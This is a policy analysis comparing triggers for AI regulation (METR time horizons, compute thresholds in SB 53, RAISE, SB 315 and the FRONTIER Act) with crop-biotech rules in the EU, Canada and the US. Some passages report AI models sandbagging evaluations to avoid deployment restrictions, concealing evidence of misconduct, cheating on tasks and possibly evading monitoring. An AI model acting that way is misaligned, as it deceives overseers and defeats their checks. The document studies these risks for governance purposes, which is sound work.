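By the central estimate, OpenAI would have to file for Sol under two of the three treatments. OpenAI could cite METR's standard method to argue that it did not have to file, and the authority could cite METR's statement that the result was not robust. Claude Mythos Preview is covered only because of the rule's wording. If the law said "more than 16 hours", an estimate of "at least 16 hours" would not be enough to establish that the model was covered.

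A method can also change after a law adopts it. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modeling, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. A model that had scored 19 hours could have dropped to 15.2, below the rule's 16-hour threshold, without any change to the model. The same could have happened to any model that scored from 16 to just under 20 hours. The law could tie each filing to the method in use on the day of the test, but then some developers would have filed because of a known error. If it applied the corrected method to everyone, some developers would have to file or withdraw filings months after release.

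The choice of success rate matters even more. Drafters might prefer an 80% time horizon because they think nobody would rely on an agent that fails half the time. When *k* is 1, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Sol's three figures would become about 2.8, 18 and 68 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's would fall to about 4 hours, well below a 16-hour threshold. The ratio depends on *k*, which differs between models. When *k* is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only one-sixteenth of the 50% horizon, so two models with the same horizon at one success rate can have very different horizons at the other.

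The argument for using a 50 percent success rate, or an even lower one, is that an attacker can often try again. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. An employer who gives an agent one important job would care more about the 80 percent figure. For a declaration duty concerned with misuse or escape, the lower success rate is probably the better choice, although it produces more filings.

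### Scores below real ability

The cause of a model's underperformance is hard to identify because weak elicitation, a developer's interest in a low result, and the model's own conduct can all produce the same low score.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show how elicitation can make models hard to compare. On simulated network attacks, the model succeeded in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general model. But Irregular used OpenAI's scaffold for the new model and its own for the older ones. GPT-5.3-Codex may be worse at these attacks than GPT-5.2 Thinking, or the scaffold may have lowered its score.

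The system card shows no sign that OpenAI tried to get low scores. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model does not appear less capable than it is. OpenAI's interest showed in how it interpreted its own framework, since it preferred the reading that required less of it. A law with precise wording and a fixed test would leave less room for such interpretation, but it would give developers more reason to seek a low score.

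OpenAI asked Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, to examine GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, but reported that the model sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that in some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This behavior is a mild form of what Cohen expects from agents that know a test could restrict them.

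In the same document, OpenAI used low scores to rule out High for AI self-improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor on real research and engineering problems from inside OpenAI. The LessWrong review described this as odd for a model that seemed clearly better, and called for OpenAI to look closely at the questions on which it had regressed. The regression may have an innocent explanation, such as training that favored other skills. But a test result that rules out a dangerous ability needs more checking than one that suggests it, because underperformance can only make a model look less capable than it is.

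### Rules that could cope with uncertain scores

Elicitation standards are the obvious remedy for weak testing. OpenAI's framework already has one, which calls for testing the model at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds, in a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats any single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. A law could adopt the same standard and also specify the test version, the success rate and the treatment of cheating, which decided Sol's score. It would need regular updates as scaffolds improve. The standard works best against careless testing. If a model underperforms of its own accord, OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes the behavior or using a conservative upper estimate of the model's capability.

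Independent testers would reduce the developer's influence but would not necessarily remove it. METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions in response. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An authority could avoid these restrictions by giving its testers a legal right of access and freedom to publish. The main problem with Sol's score would remain, because it came from the model's behavior and the shortage of long tasks, not from pressure by OpenAI.

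Testers also rely on what a developer tells them about its internal systems. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported misconduct by its models, including attempts to conceal evidence, and praised the company's extensive internal monitoring. But it cautioned that testing before deployment could not show whether models were learning to evade that monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face came the following month, and OpenAI did not detect it on its own.

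A more promising reply is to treat a model as over the threshold when its developer is uncertain, as OpenAI did for cyber ability. A developer would have to file unless it could show that its model was below the threshold. For METR's measure, this means using the high end of the interval. In the table above, that rule covers Claude Mythos Preview, and Sol under every treatment of cheating, but not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also encourages thorough testing, because careless testing produces a wide interval and makes a filing more likely. The rule suits a declaration better than a ban, since a ban based on an interval that runs to 11,400 hours could prohibit almost anything.

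But a wider interval doesn't protect against underperformance. A model that consistently does worse than it could may get a low score with a narrow interval, which would look like a precise measurement. It would help to add a safety margin by setting the threshold below the level that worries the authority. No sensible margin could cover the 24-fold gap between Sol's lowest and highest estimates, but a margin can move the trigger to a range where the test works well. With a 4-hour threshold, Sol would be covered under all three treatments of cheating and at both ends of each interval METR gave for it. Claude Mythos Preview would also be covered, and only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be in doubt.

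The drawback of a low threshold is that many more models would soon pass it. Aigazine cites a doubling time of around 123 days for METR's time horizons. At that rate, the leading models would pass a 4-hour threshold about eight months before a 16-hour one, and other developers' models would follow. The authority could raise the threshold as METR or another tester added longer tasks, but the threshold would then depend on the quality of the test as well as the danger of the models.

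All of these replies depend on testing a finished model. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That argument supports a rule requiring a developer to file a notice based on its previous model's score. If such a rule used the high end of the earlier model's estimate, an argument about the new model's score could not have delayed the notice.

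## How crop regulators chose between the method and the result

Crop regulators have faced a similar choice for decades and have tried both approaches. A breeder can make a plant tolerate a weedkiller by crossing it with a hardier relative, by altering its DNA with radiation or chemicals, by inserting genes from another species, or by editing the plant's own genes. In the European Union, the technique has mostly determined whether a new plant needs a safety review, while in Canada the trait alone determines it. The United States based its trigger on technique in 1987, moved toward traits in 2020, and went back after a court struck down the new rule.

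### Europe's method trigger

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) covers organisms whose genetic material people have altered in ways that do not occur through natural breeding. According to Agence Europe's *ECJ says EU rules apply to new GMOs*, these organisms need a risk assessment and authorization before sale, and sellers must label them and keep them traceable.

The directive exempts mutagenesis, which changes a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. In 2001 this mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, came later. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups brought a case in France, and the country's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exemption covered the newer techniques.

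In January 2018, the court's Advocate General, Michal Bobek, advised that mutagenesis was exempt in principle from GMO regulation (Agence Europe, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are not, in principle, governed by GMO regulation*). In July, the court disagreed, counting all products of mutagenesis as GMOs and exempting only those made by techniques with a history of conventional use and a long safety record (Kamann and Cook 2018, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union*). Member states may still set their own rules for the exempt plants.

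If radiation and gene editing produced the same small change in a wheat gene, the edited wheat needed full authorization after the ruling and the irradiated wheat did not. An inspector who looked only at that change could not tell which technique the breeder had used, so enforcement would depend on the breeder's records.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved replacement rules for gene-edited plants by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) covers plants made with certain "new genomic techniques", or NGTs, and divides them into two groups. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, NGT-1 plants have changes that are limited in number and type and could also have come from conventional breeding. Once an authority verifies this,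 the law treats them like conventional plants, although their seed bags must carry an "NGT-1" label. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the GMO rules.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces an insecticide cannot be NGT-1, however small the genetic change. The law's trigger therefore combines the technique, the size of the change and the trait. The law entered into force on July 16, 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). It applies two years later, so the 2018 ruling still governs gene-edited plants until July 2028.

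### Canada's result trigger

Canada reviews "plants with novel traits". The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2009) defines these as plants with an intentionally introduced trait, "regardless of method", if the trait is new to cultivated populations of the species in Canada and the plant could significantly harm the environment. The trait may come from genetic engineering, mutagenesis or conventional crossing, so changing the technique does not exempt a plant from review.

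This trigger requires more judgment. Developers decide for themselves whether their plant is novel, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Directive 94-08*, though the agency strongly encourages them to ask for its opinion. The agency hears only about the plants that developers bring to it, so nobody can count the plants that developers wrongly judged not to be novel.

An older version of the same directive also covered traits present "at a level significantly outside the range" normal for the species. If existing varieties of a crop contain 2 to 5 percent of a compound, it is hard to say whether a new variety with 6 percent is significantly outside the range. Inf'OGM, a French organization that monitors GMO policy, reports that the agency's newer guidelines aim "to minimize subjective interpretation". The 2023 guidance kept the product-based approach and left the decision with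 breeders, according to the American Seed Trade Association's *Canadian Food Inspection Agency Finalizes Guidance on Plants with Novel Traits* (2023).

Canada's food rules depend only partly on results. Under 2022 guidance from the health ministry, a genetically modified plant needs review as a novel food if the final plant contains foreign DNA, or if the modification alters certain characteristics, for example by introducing a known allergen (FDLI's *Gene Edited Plants Get Lighter Regulatory Touch in New Health Canada Guidance* (2022)). Foreign DNA is evidence of the method and does not directly show whether the food is harmful. But an inspector can look for it in the plant, which makes it easier to check than a breeder's account of the technique.

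### The bluegrass that fell outside the American rule

US regulators adapted their original trigger from a law against plant pests, organisms that injure plants or make them sick. In 1987 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, began requiring authorization for engineered plants that it classified as pests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), a plant fell into this class if its developer had used a plant pest to create it. This covered most engineered plants at the time, because developers usually carried new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that can cause plant tumors, and switched the genes on with DNA from plant viruses.

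Scotts Miracle-Gro, an Ohio lawn-care company, developed two grasses that show how much this ingredient mattered. Both tolerate glyphosate, a herbicide that kills most weeds, and Scotts made both with a gene gun, which fires DNA into plant cells on metal particles.

The first was a creeping bentgrass for golf courses, developed with Monsanto. APHIS regulated it because some of its new DNA came from *Agrobacterium* and a cauliflower virus. None of this DNA could make the grass infectious, according to APHIS's *Preliminary Plant Pest Risk Assessment* (2015). The companies still had to show that the bentgrass was unlikely to pose a plant pest risk before APHIS would deregulate it. They ran more than 90 experiments at 65 locations between 1999 and 2003, partly to learn whether it might become a weed.

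The second was a Kentucky bluegrass for lawns. This time Scotts took the tolerance gene from thale cress, a small flowering plant, and other genetic material from rice and corn. In September 2010 it asked APHIS to confirm that the rule did not apply. APHIS agreed in July 2011, because the grass, the sources of its new DNA and the method involved no plant pest (APHIS's *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011)). In a separate notice, APHIS declined to regulate the bluegrass as a noxious weed.

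Scotts could now test and sell the bluegrass without federal approval, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011), which summarized a New York Times report. The same report noted that a different engineered grass had already escaped company test plots and established itself in the wild. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Hole in the Regulation of GMOs that Kudzu Could Fit Through* adds that Scotts employees were going to plant the bluegrass at their homes.

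Beyond Pesticides (2012) cites critics who thought Scotts had designed the grass to avoid review. Scotts's letter to APHIS did argue that the rule should not apply because the grass contained no pest material. But Scotts may also have had technical reasons, since genome sequencing had made it easier to find suitable control elements in plants. Avoiding *Agrobacterium* usually has a drawback. Ledford's *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass* quotes a Bayer researcher who said that most of the industry still preferred the bacterium because the gene gun often inserts genes in several broken copies. Scotts had already accepted that drawback for the bentgrass, and only had to change where the DNA came from.

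The table shows how the three systems would treat glyphosate-tolerant grasses made in different ways.

| How the breeder made the grass tolerant | US plant-pest rule | EU directive after 2018 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted genes, with some DNA from a plant pest | Covered | Covered | Depends on the trait |
| Inserted genes, with no DNA from a plant pest | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the trait |
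| Edited the grass's own genes, leaving no pest DNA | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the trait |
| Exposed seeds to radiation | Not covered | Exempt, unless a member state regulates it | Depends on the trait |

The American rule and the EU directive both use method triggers, but they treat new techniques in opposite ways. The American rule named the material that brought a plant under review, so a new technique was outside it by default. The EU directive defines its scope broadly and exempts only a few techniques, so it covers a new technique until legislators exempt it.

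### What the American trigger missed and cost

After the bluegrass decision, other developers sent APHIS letters asking "Am I Regulated?" Until 2011, every engineered plant grown outdoors had gone through a notification or permit process, according to Greg Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest. By the end of 2019, APHIS had decided that more than 85 plants were outside its authority. *Advancing genome editing to improve the sustainability and resiliency of animal agriculture* counts 110 gene-edited plants among the inquiries from 2011 to 2020.

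*Lessons for a SECURE Future* (George, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) compared 170 of these letters with the 131 petitions developers had filed since the 1990s to release regulated plants from oversight. The letters arrived at about four times the yearly rate of the petitions. Small and medium-sized companies sent 86 letters and universities sent 46, while large companies filed 107 of the petitions. This way around the trigger may therefore have mostly helped developers who could not easily afford a full review. But the comparison is uneven because a letter costs little and can come early in research, while a petition requires extensive data and sets off an environmental review.

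APHIS also learned less from the letters. Petitions are public, but a developer could withhold details from a letter as trade secrets. Shank (2012) told APHIS in *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality Kentucky Bluegrass* that Scotts would test a second engineered bluegrass, but he withheld the names of the donor genes. Developers also didn't have to send a letter, so they could sell an unregulated plant without telling APHIS.

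### The 2020 rule and the court

APHIS had known about the weakness for years. It announced in 2004 that it would revise the rule, and it published proposals in 2008 and 2017 that would have covered engineered plants likely to become weeds. It withdrew both, the first after receiving more than 88,000 comments.

The final rule, APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2020), dropped the weed provision but moved the trigger toward traits. An engineered plant needed review if it had a new combination of species, trait and mechanism of action (the biochemical process that produces the trait), whether or not its DNA came from a pest. George and colleagues report that an initial review could take up to 180 days, and APHIS estimated that a full evaluation would take up to 15 months. A rival's new glyphosate-tolerant bluegrass would probably have needed review, but Scotts'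 would not, because the rule preserved the exemptions APHIS had granted by letter.

The rule also exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could produce, and developers could decide for themselves whether they qualified. Farm and environmental groups sued. In December 2024 Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California vacated the whole rule because of two failures by APHIS:

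- It had said for over a decade that the pest trigger missed potentially harmful weeds, then kept weeds out of the new trigger without addressing those concerns.
- It assumed that conventionally bred plants pose acceptable risks, without acknowledging a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in its own record that had rejected the assumption.

Donato did not object to using traits. He upheld the exemption for combinations that APHIS had already judged safe, because there the agency had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained why 30 years of its own reviews outweighed it. He also did not find that the law required a weed trigger, so a better explanation might have saved the rule.

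Developers had obtained exemptions for at least 99 plants by then. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, decisions issued before the ruling remain valid. Between January and March 2025, the agency restarted its older processes, which use the plant-pest definition that had left the bluegrass unregulated.

### How far the comparison holds

A plant's trait is much easier to test than an AI model's ability. The new DNA in the bentgrass passed stably from one generation to the next, and a tester could check the grass's tolerance by spraying it with glyphosate. An AI model's ability depends on its prompts and scaffold, so no check that simple exists for it. Canada's trigger therefore looks more reliable than an equivalent AI trigger would be.

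But crop regulators also face a hard measurement problem. Whether a grass becomes a weed depends on the climate and the plants around it, so Scotts and Monsanto tested the bentgrass in several climate zones. An AI model's dangerous abilities are more like weediness than herbicide tolerance. Studying the bentgrass's weediness took five years of field trials, and even then the evidence came from the companies.

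Incentives differ as well. Scotts had little reason to hide a tolerance it wanted to advertise, though plant developers do have reason to play down traits that nobody would pay for, such as weediness. An AI developer may prefer a low score on a test of cyberattacks if a high one brings new duties. Also, a grass, unlike a model, cannot recognize a trial and behave differently during it.

The crop cases are more encouraging about using method triggers for declarations. APHIS's trigger required developers to notify the agency or get a permit before outdoor trials, and the trial results informed its later decision on whether to release the plant from regulation. The trigger was a poor guide to danger, but it gave the agency early notice without anyone having to measure the plant first. A declaration of AI training would also give early notice.

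A rule that names reinforcement learning has the same weakness that the bluegrass revealed in the plant-pest rule, because developers can train agents by imitation instead. To make the trigger harder to avoid, drafters could follow the European model and cover all training on multi-step tasks except for listed kinds. This would cover many harmless projects until someone updated the list, as happened with gene editing. Europe will have taken ten years from the 2018 ruling to apply its new law, and an AI rule would need much faster revision.

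An exemption for familiar cases would also be harder to write for AI than for crops. APHIS could rely on three decades of reviews when it exempted combinations of plant, trait and mechanism. The closest AI equivalent might be a combination of starting model, training data and scaffold, but users can change the scaffold after release.

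## American laws that count reinforcement learning toward a compute total

Most American legislators who have regulated advanced AI have based their rules on the number of operations a developer uses in training, which differs from both of the crop regulators' approaches. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and a bill in Congress would apply the same approach nationwide. All four texts name reinforcement learning, but only as one source of operations to include in the total.

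California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match it in March 2026. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share "the same core regulatory template". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, after publishing an earlier draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Congress has not enacted the bill.

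### One definition in four texts

All four texts place their duties on companies that develop a "frontier model". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

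The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this wording, as does the engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted Illinois law counts the same things. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figure and list, except that its list ends with "other substantial modification".

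All four laws define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can adapt to many tasks. A system trained only to steer warehouse robots would therefore fall outside the definition, however many operations its training used.

### A sum in which post-training crosses the line

Suppose a company trains a model in four stages (the figures are invented):

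| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 1 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning on short software tasks | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning on day-long software tasks | 2 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 |

After the third stage, the company could release the model without any duties under these laws. The model's compute total passes 10^26 70 percent of the way through the fourth stage. Cooley notes the same possibility in its analysis of the New York law.

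Reinforcement learning matters here only because its operations count toward the total. If the company had used the last 2 × 10^25 operations for more pretraining, it would have the same duties. A rival that pretrained a smaller model with 2 × 10^25 operations and then gave it the same two rounds of agentic training would use about 5.5 × 10^25 in total and have none of these duties. Another company would have them if it used 1.2 × 10^26 operations on pretraining alone.

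How often reinforcement learning pushes a model over the threshold of 10^26 operations depends on its share of the total. If post-training makes up a share *s* of all operations, a model crosses the threshold when its pretraining exceeds (1 − *s*) × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cite industry observers who put the share at 10 to 20 percent. At 20 percent, post-training changes the result only for models with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations of pretraining. At 50 percent, the range would start at 5 × 10^25.

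Counting compute solves the relabeling problem with method triggers, because a developer that calls its reinforcement learning "fine-tuning", or replaces it with imitation learning, still has to count the operations. But imitation learning needs far fewer operations, so a developer that switches to it may stay under the threshold without misreporting anything.

### What the sum leaves open

The definition is short and leaves several points about agentic training unclear. Suppose the company above used 2.5 × 10^25 of its reinforcement learning operations to generate attempts at the tasks and 1 × 10^25 to adjust the model's weights. If only the adjustments count, its total is 8.1 × 10^25 and it has no duties. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes the attempts, since there is nothing to learn from without them, but none of the four definitions makes this explicit.

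Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions of this kind, and the wording of the statutes answers some of them better than others:

- The laws do not mention the operations that a teacher model uses to write training data.
- Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy. It is unclear whether the repeated part counts twice.
- A future model might keep learning while customers use it. If that is fine-tuning, its total would rise every day, and almost any popular model would eventually pass 10^26.
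- A covered model might discover a much more efficient design for its successor. The successor would start from zero, because the laws add up only what a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

They also worry that states could answer these questions differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not another.

It can also be hard to tell when a developer becomes covered. SB 53 covers a developer that has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. If the company in the example planned all four stages from the beginning, it became a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining. If it decided on the fourth stage only after seeing the results of the third, it became one when it made that decision. An authority would need the company's planning documents to know which happened. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the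 phrase about intention, so it is harder to say whether an unfinished run counts.

It is also unclear who counts as the developer when one company modifies another's model. Under a literal reading, a small team that fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could have that whole total counted as its own. An Illinois Senate amendment would have made an unaffiliated person who modified a frontier model the developer of the new version, if that version met the definition, and the original developer would not have been responsible for it. The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly does not include this clause.

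### The size of the company

Crossing 10^26 operations brings fairly light duties. The developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the authority about serious incidents, and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", so the trigger for them combines compute with company size.

In the three states, a developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's original act defined large developers by their spending on compute, but legislators replaced that test with California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

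The FRONTIER Act defines large developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the earlier draft applied the $50 million floor to every frontier developer. The introduced bill applies it only to large and very large developers.

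The two approaches sort companies differently. All four invented companies below have trained a model past 10^26 operations:

| Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $900 million | $800 million | Large | Not large |
| $100 million | $150 million | $3 billion | Not large | Large |
| None | None | $4 billion | Not large | Not large |
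| $4 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large |

The third company is worrying because a laboratory with rich investors and no product could train very capable agents for its own use without ever reaching the large tier, which requires revenue under both approaches. The federal bill would cover such a laboratory if it joined its two conditions with "or" instead of "and".

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

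These laws address a model's capabilities only for developers that qualify as large. Those developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set those thresholds. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are examples of such thresholds, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a framework of this kind.

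The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things: help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evade the control of its developer or user. The last two describe an agent acting alone, so autonomy is central to what legislators fear, even though it plays no part in deciding whom they regulate.

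This arrangement avoids some of the problems with capability triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties decided whether the law applied, developers would have a reason not to look for them. SB 53 covers a developer before it runs any test, so a low score cannot exempt it. Once covered, however, a company still has an incentive to write vague or high thresholds, because they leave it with less to do and less to violate.

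The four texts differ most in who checks the developer's work. SB 53 requires developers to describe in a framework how they use outside assessors. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor must have no financial stake in the developer, but it checks compliance with the statute, so a company with undemanding thresholds could pass.

The FRONTIER Act would come closer to requiring an outside judgment of capability than any of the state laws. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Large developers would need an annual audit. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. This depends on assessors who can measure capability, and METR's results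 for GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard that can be.

### What the companies file

New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act each require a large developer to file a statement before it may develop a frontier model. The contents have little to do with training, though the requirement resembles a declaration duty. New York's disclosure statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years. The federal version is similar but annual, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day without one.

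Neither list covers whether the developer is using reinforcement learning, how many operations it plans to use, or what the model can do. However, New York's law also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the program, and the engrossed Illinois text has a similar phrase, so either agency might be able to add a question about agentic training without new legislation. The outcome would be uncertain, because a company could object that legislators had in mind information like the owners and contacts listed.

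Authorities are more likely to learn about agents through two other channels. Large developers must send a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and within 72 hours under the other three texts.

Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, drops that condition. If an agent escaped and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the FRONTIER Act would require a report of the loss of control. SB 53 would require one only under a different clause, such as the one on models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. Any report would come after the training that produced the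 agent.

### Who may change the numbers

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. She would review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted.

The bill also requires her to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. These instructions can conflict. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and three years later better methods produce it with 5 × 10^25. Under these criteria the threshold should fall, but only Congress could lower it. Read literally, the bill would not even let her reverse a mistaken increase.

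The one-way power protects smaller companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, and it responds to the common complaint that fixed compute thresholds cover too many models as training gets cheaper. But it doesn't help the law cover a team that trains a capable agent by imitation with little compute, and each increase in the threshold would move that team further outside the law.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The legislature would have to make any change. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

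These criteria favor compute and company size. Outsiders can't easily see a training method, and a capability score comes too late.

The federal bill's sponsors want it to replace the state laws. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the bill's preemption clause targets. The clause would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. If it became law, California's recommendations might have little state law left to change.

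California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer (lead author), Ziosi and several others, lists three of the main choices still ahead: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims.

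Ziosi and her co-authors think California needs better capacity to evaluate models and should make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would be hard to see in a count of training operations. Their guidance could be influential, partly because one of them now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

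### The case for and against counting operations

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which set out the "trust but verify" approach. Thresholds were one of the report's four pillars, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, and were meant to focus on highly capable models that pose exceptional risks rather than regulate all AI. The legislature gave a similar reason in the preamble to SB 53, saying that it wanted to follow the frontier of research without burdening smaller companies behind it. It acknowledged that those companies' models might also become dangerous one day and that it might then need another law.

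Compute worked well as a trigger while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives three reasons. Governments can track the scarce chips and large amounts of energy that big training runs need. Researchers could also roughly predict a model's performance from the compute and data used to train it, so officials had some warning of what was coming. Finally, the regulatory burden fell on companies rich enough to bear it.

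In January 2025, Caputo wrote that this period might be ending. He cited reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, when leading models already used around 15 trillion. He argued that if progress came from other techniques, laws that rely on scale would become less effective just as the new techniques added risk. He acknowledged that his evidence on the limits of pretraining was early and disputed. The shift toward reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the part of his argument that matters for agents, has continued since.

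The state laws answered part of this criticism by adding reinforcement learning to the total, but they give every operation the same weight. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that many people in the industry expect powerful reinforcement learning methods to need much less compute than pretraining. If 10^25 operations of agentic training add more ability than 10^25 operations of pretraining, two models with equal totals can differ greatly in ability, and a model that worries a regulator may have a smaller total than one that does not.

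The sum also leaves out the compute that a model uses while it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It does better on many tasks the longer it reasons. Its small version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047, which was vetoed that month, almost certainly would not have covered it. They add that dozens of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, though each falls below the threshold.

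The compute threshold also left gaps in practice. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). DeepSeek's latest models did not, although CAISI found in tests that they were far easier to hijack than similar American models. That result concerns weak defenses rather than autonomy, but a hijacked agent can do harm its developer never intended.

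Compute can still be a useful trigger despite these failures, which are mostly models that a threshold misses. A legislature can accept some missed models if it wants to watch the leading companies. Missed models matter more if it wants to learn about agentic training wherever it happens.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers themselves instead of counting operations. Their example clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if managed badly. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures.

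Under this kind of declaration duty, a covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model or when post-training turns an old one into something else. Between reports, it would disclose decisions likely to produce a substantial gain in capability, including "some new form of training". Agentic training would be reportable under that language whatever the developer called it. The duty would also cover risks not tied to a single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

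The number would probably need fewer updates too, since the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than their models. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses this type of trigger. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

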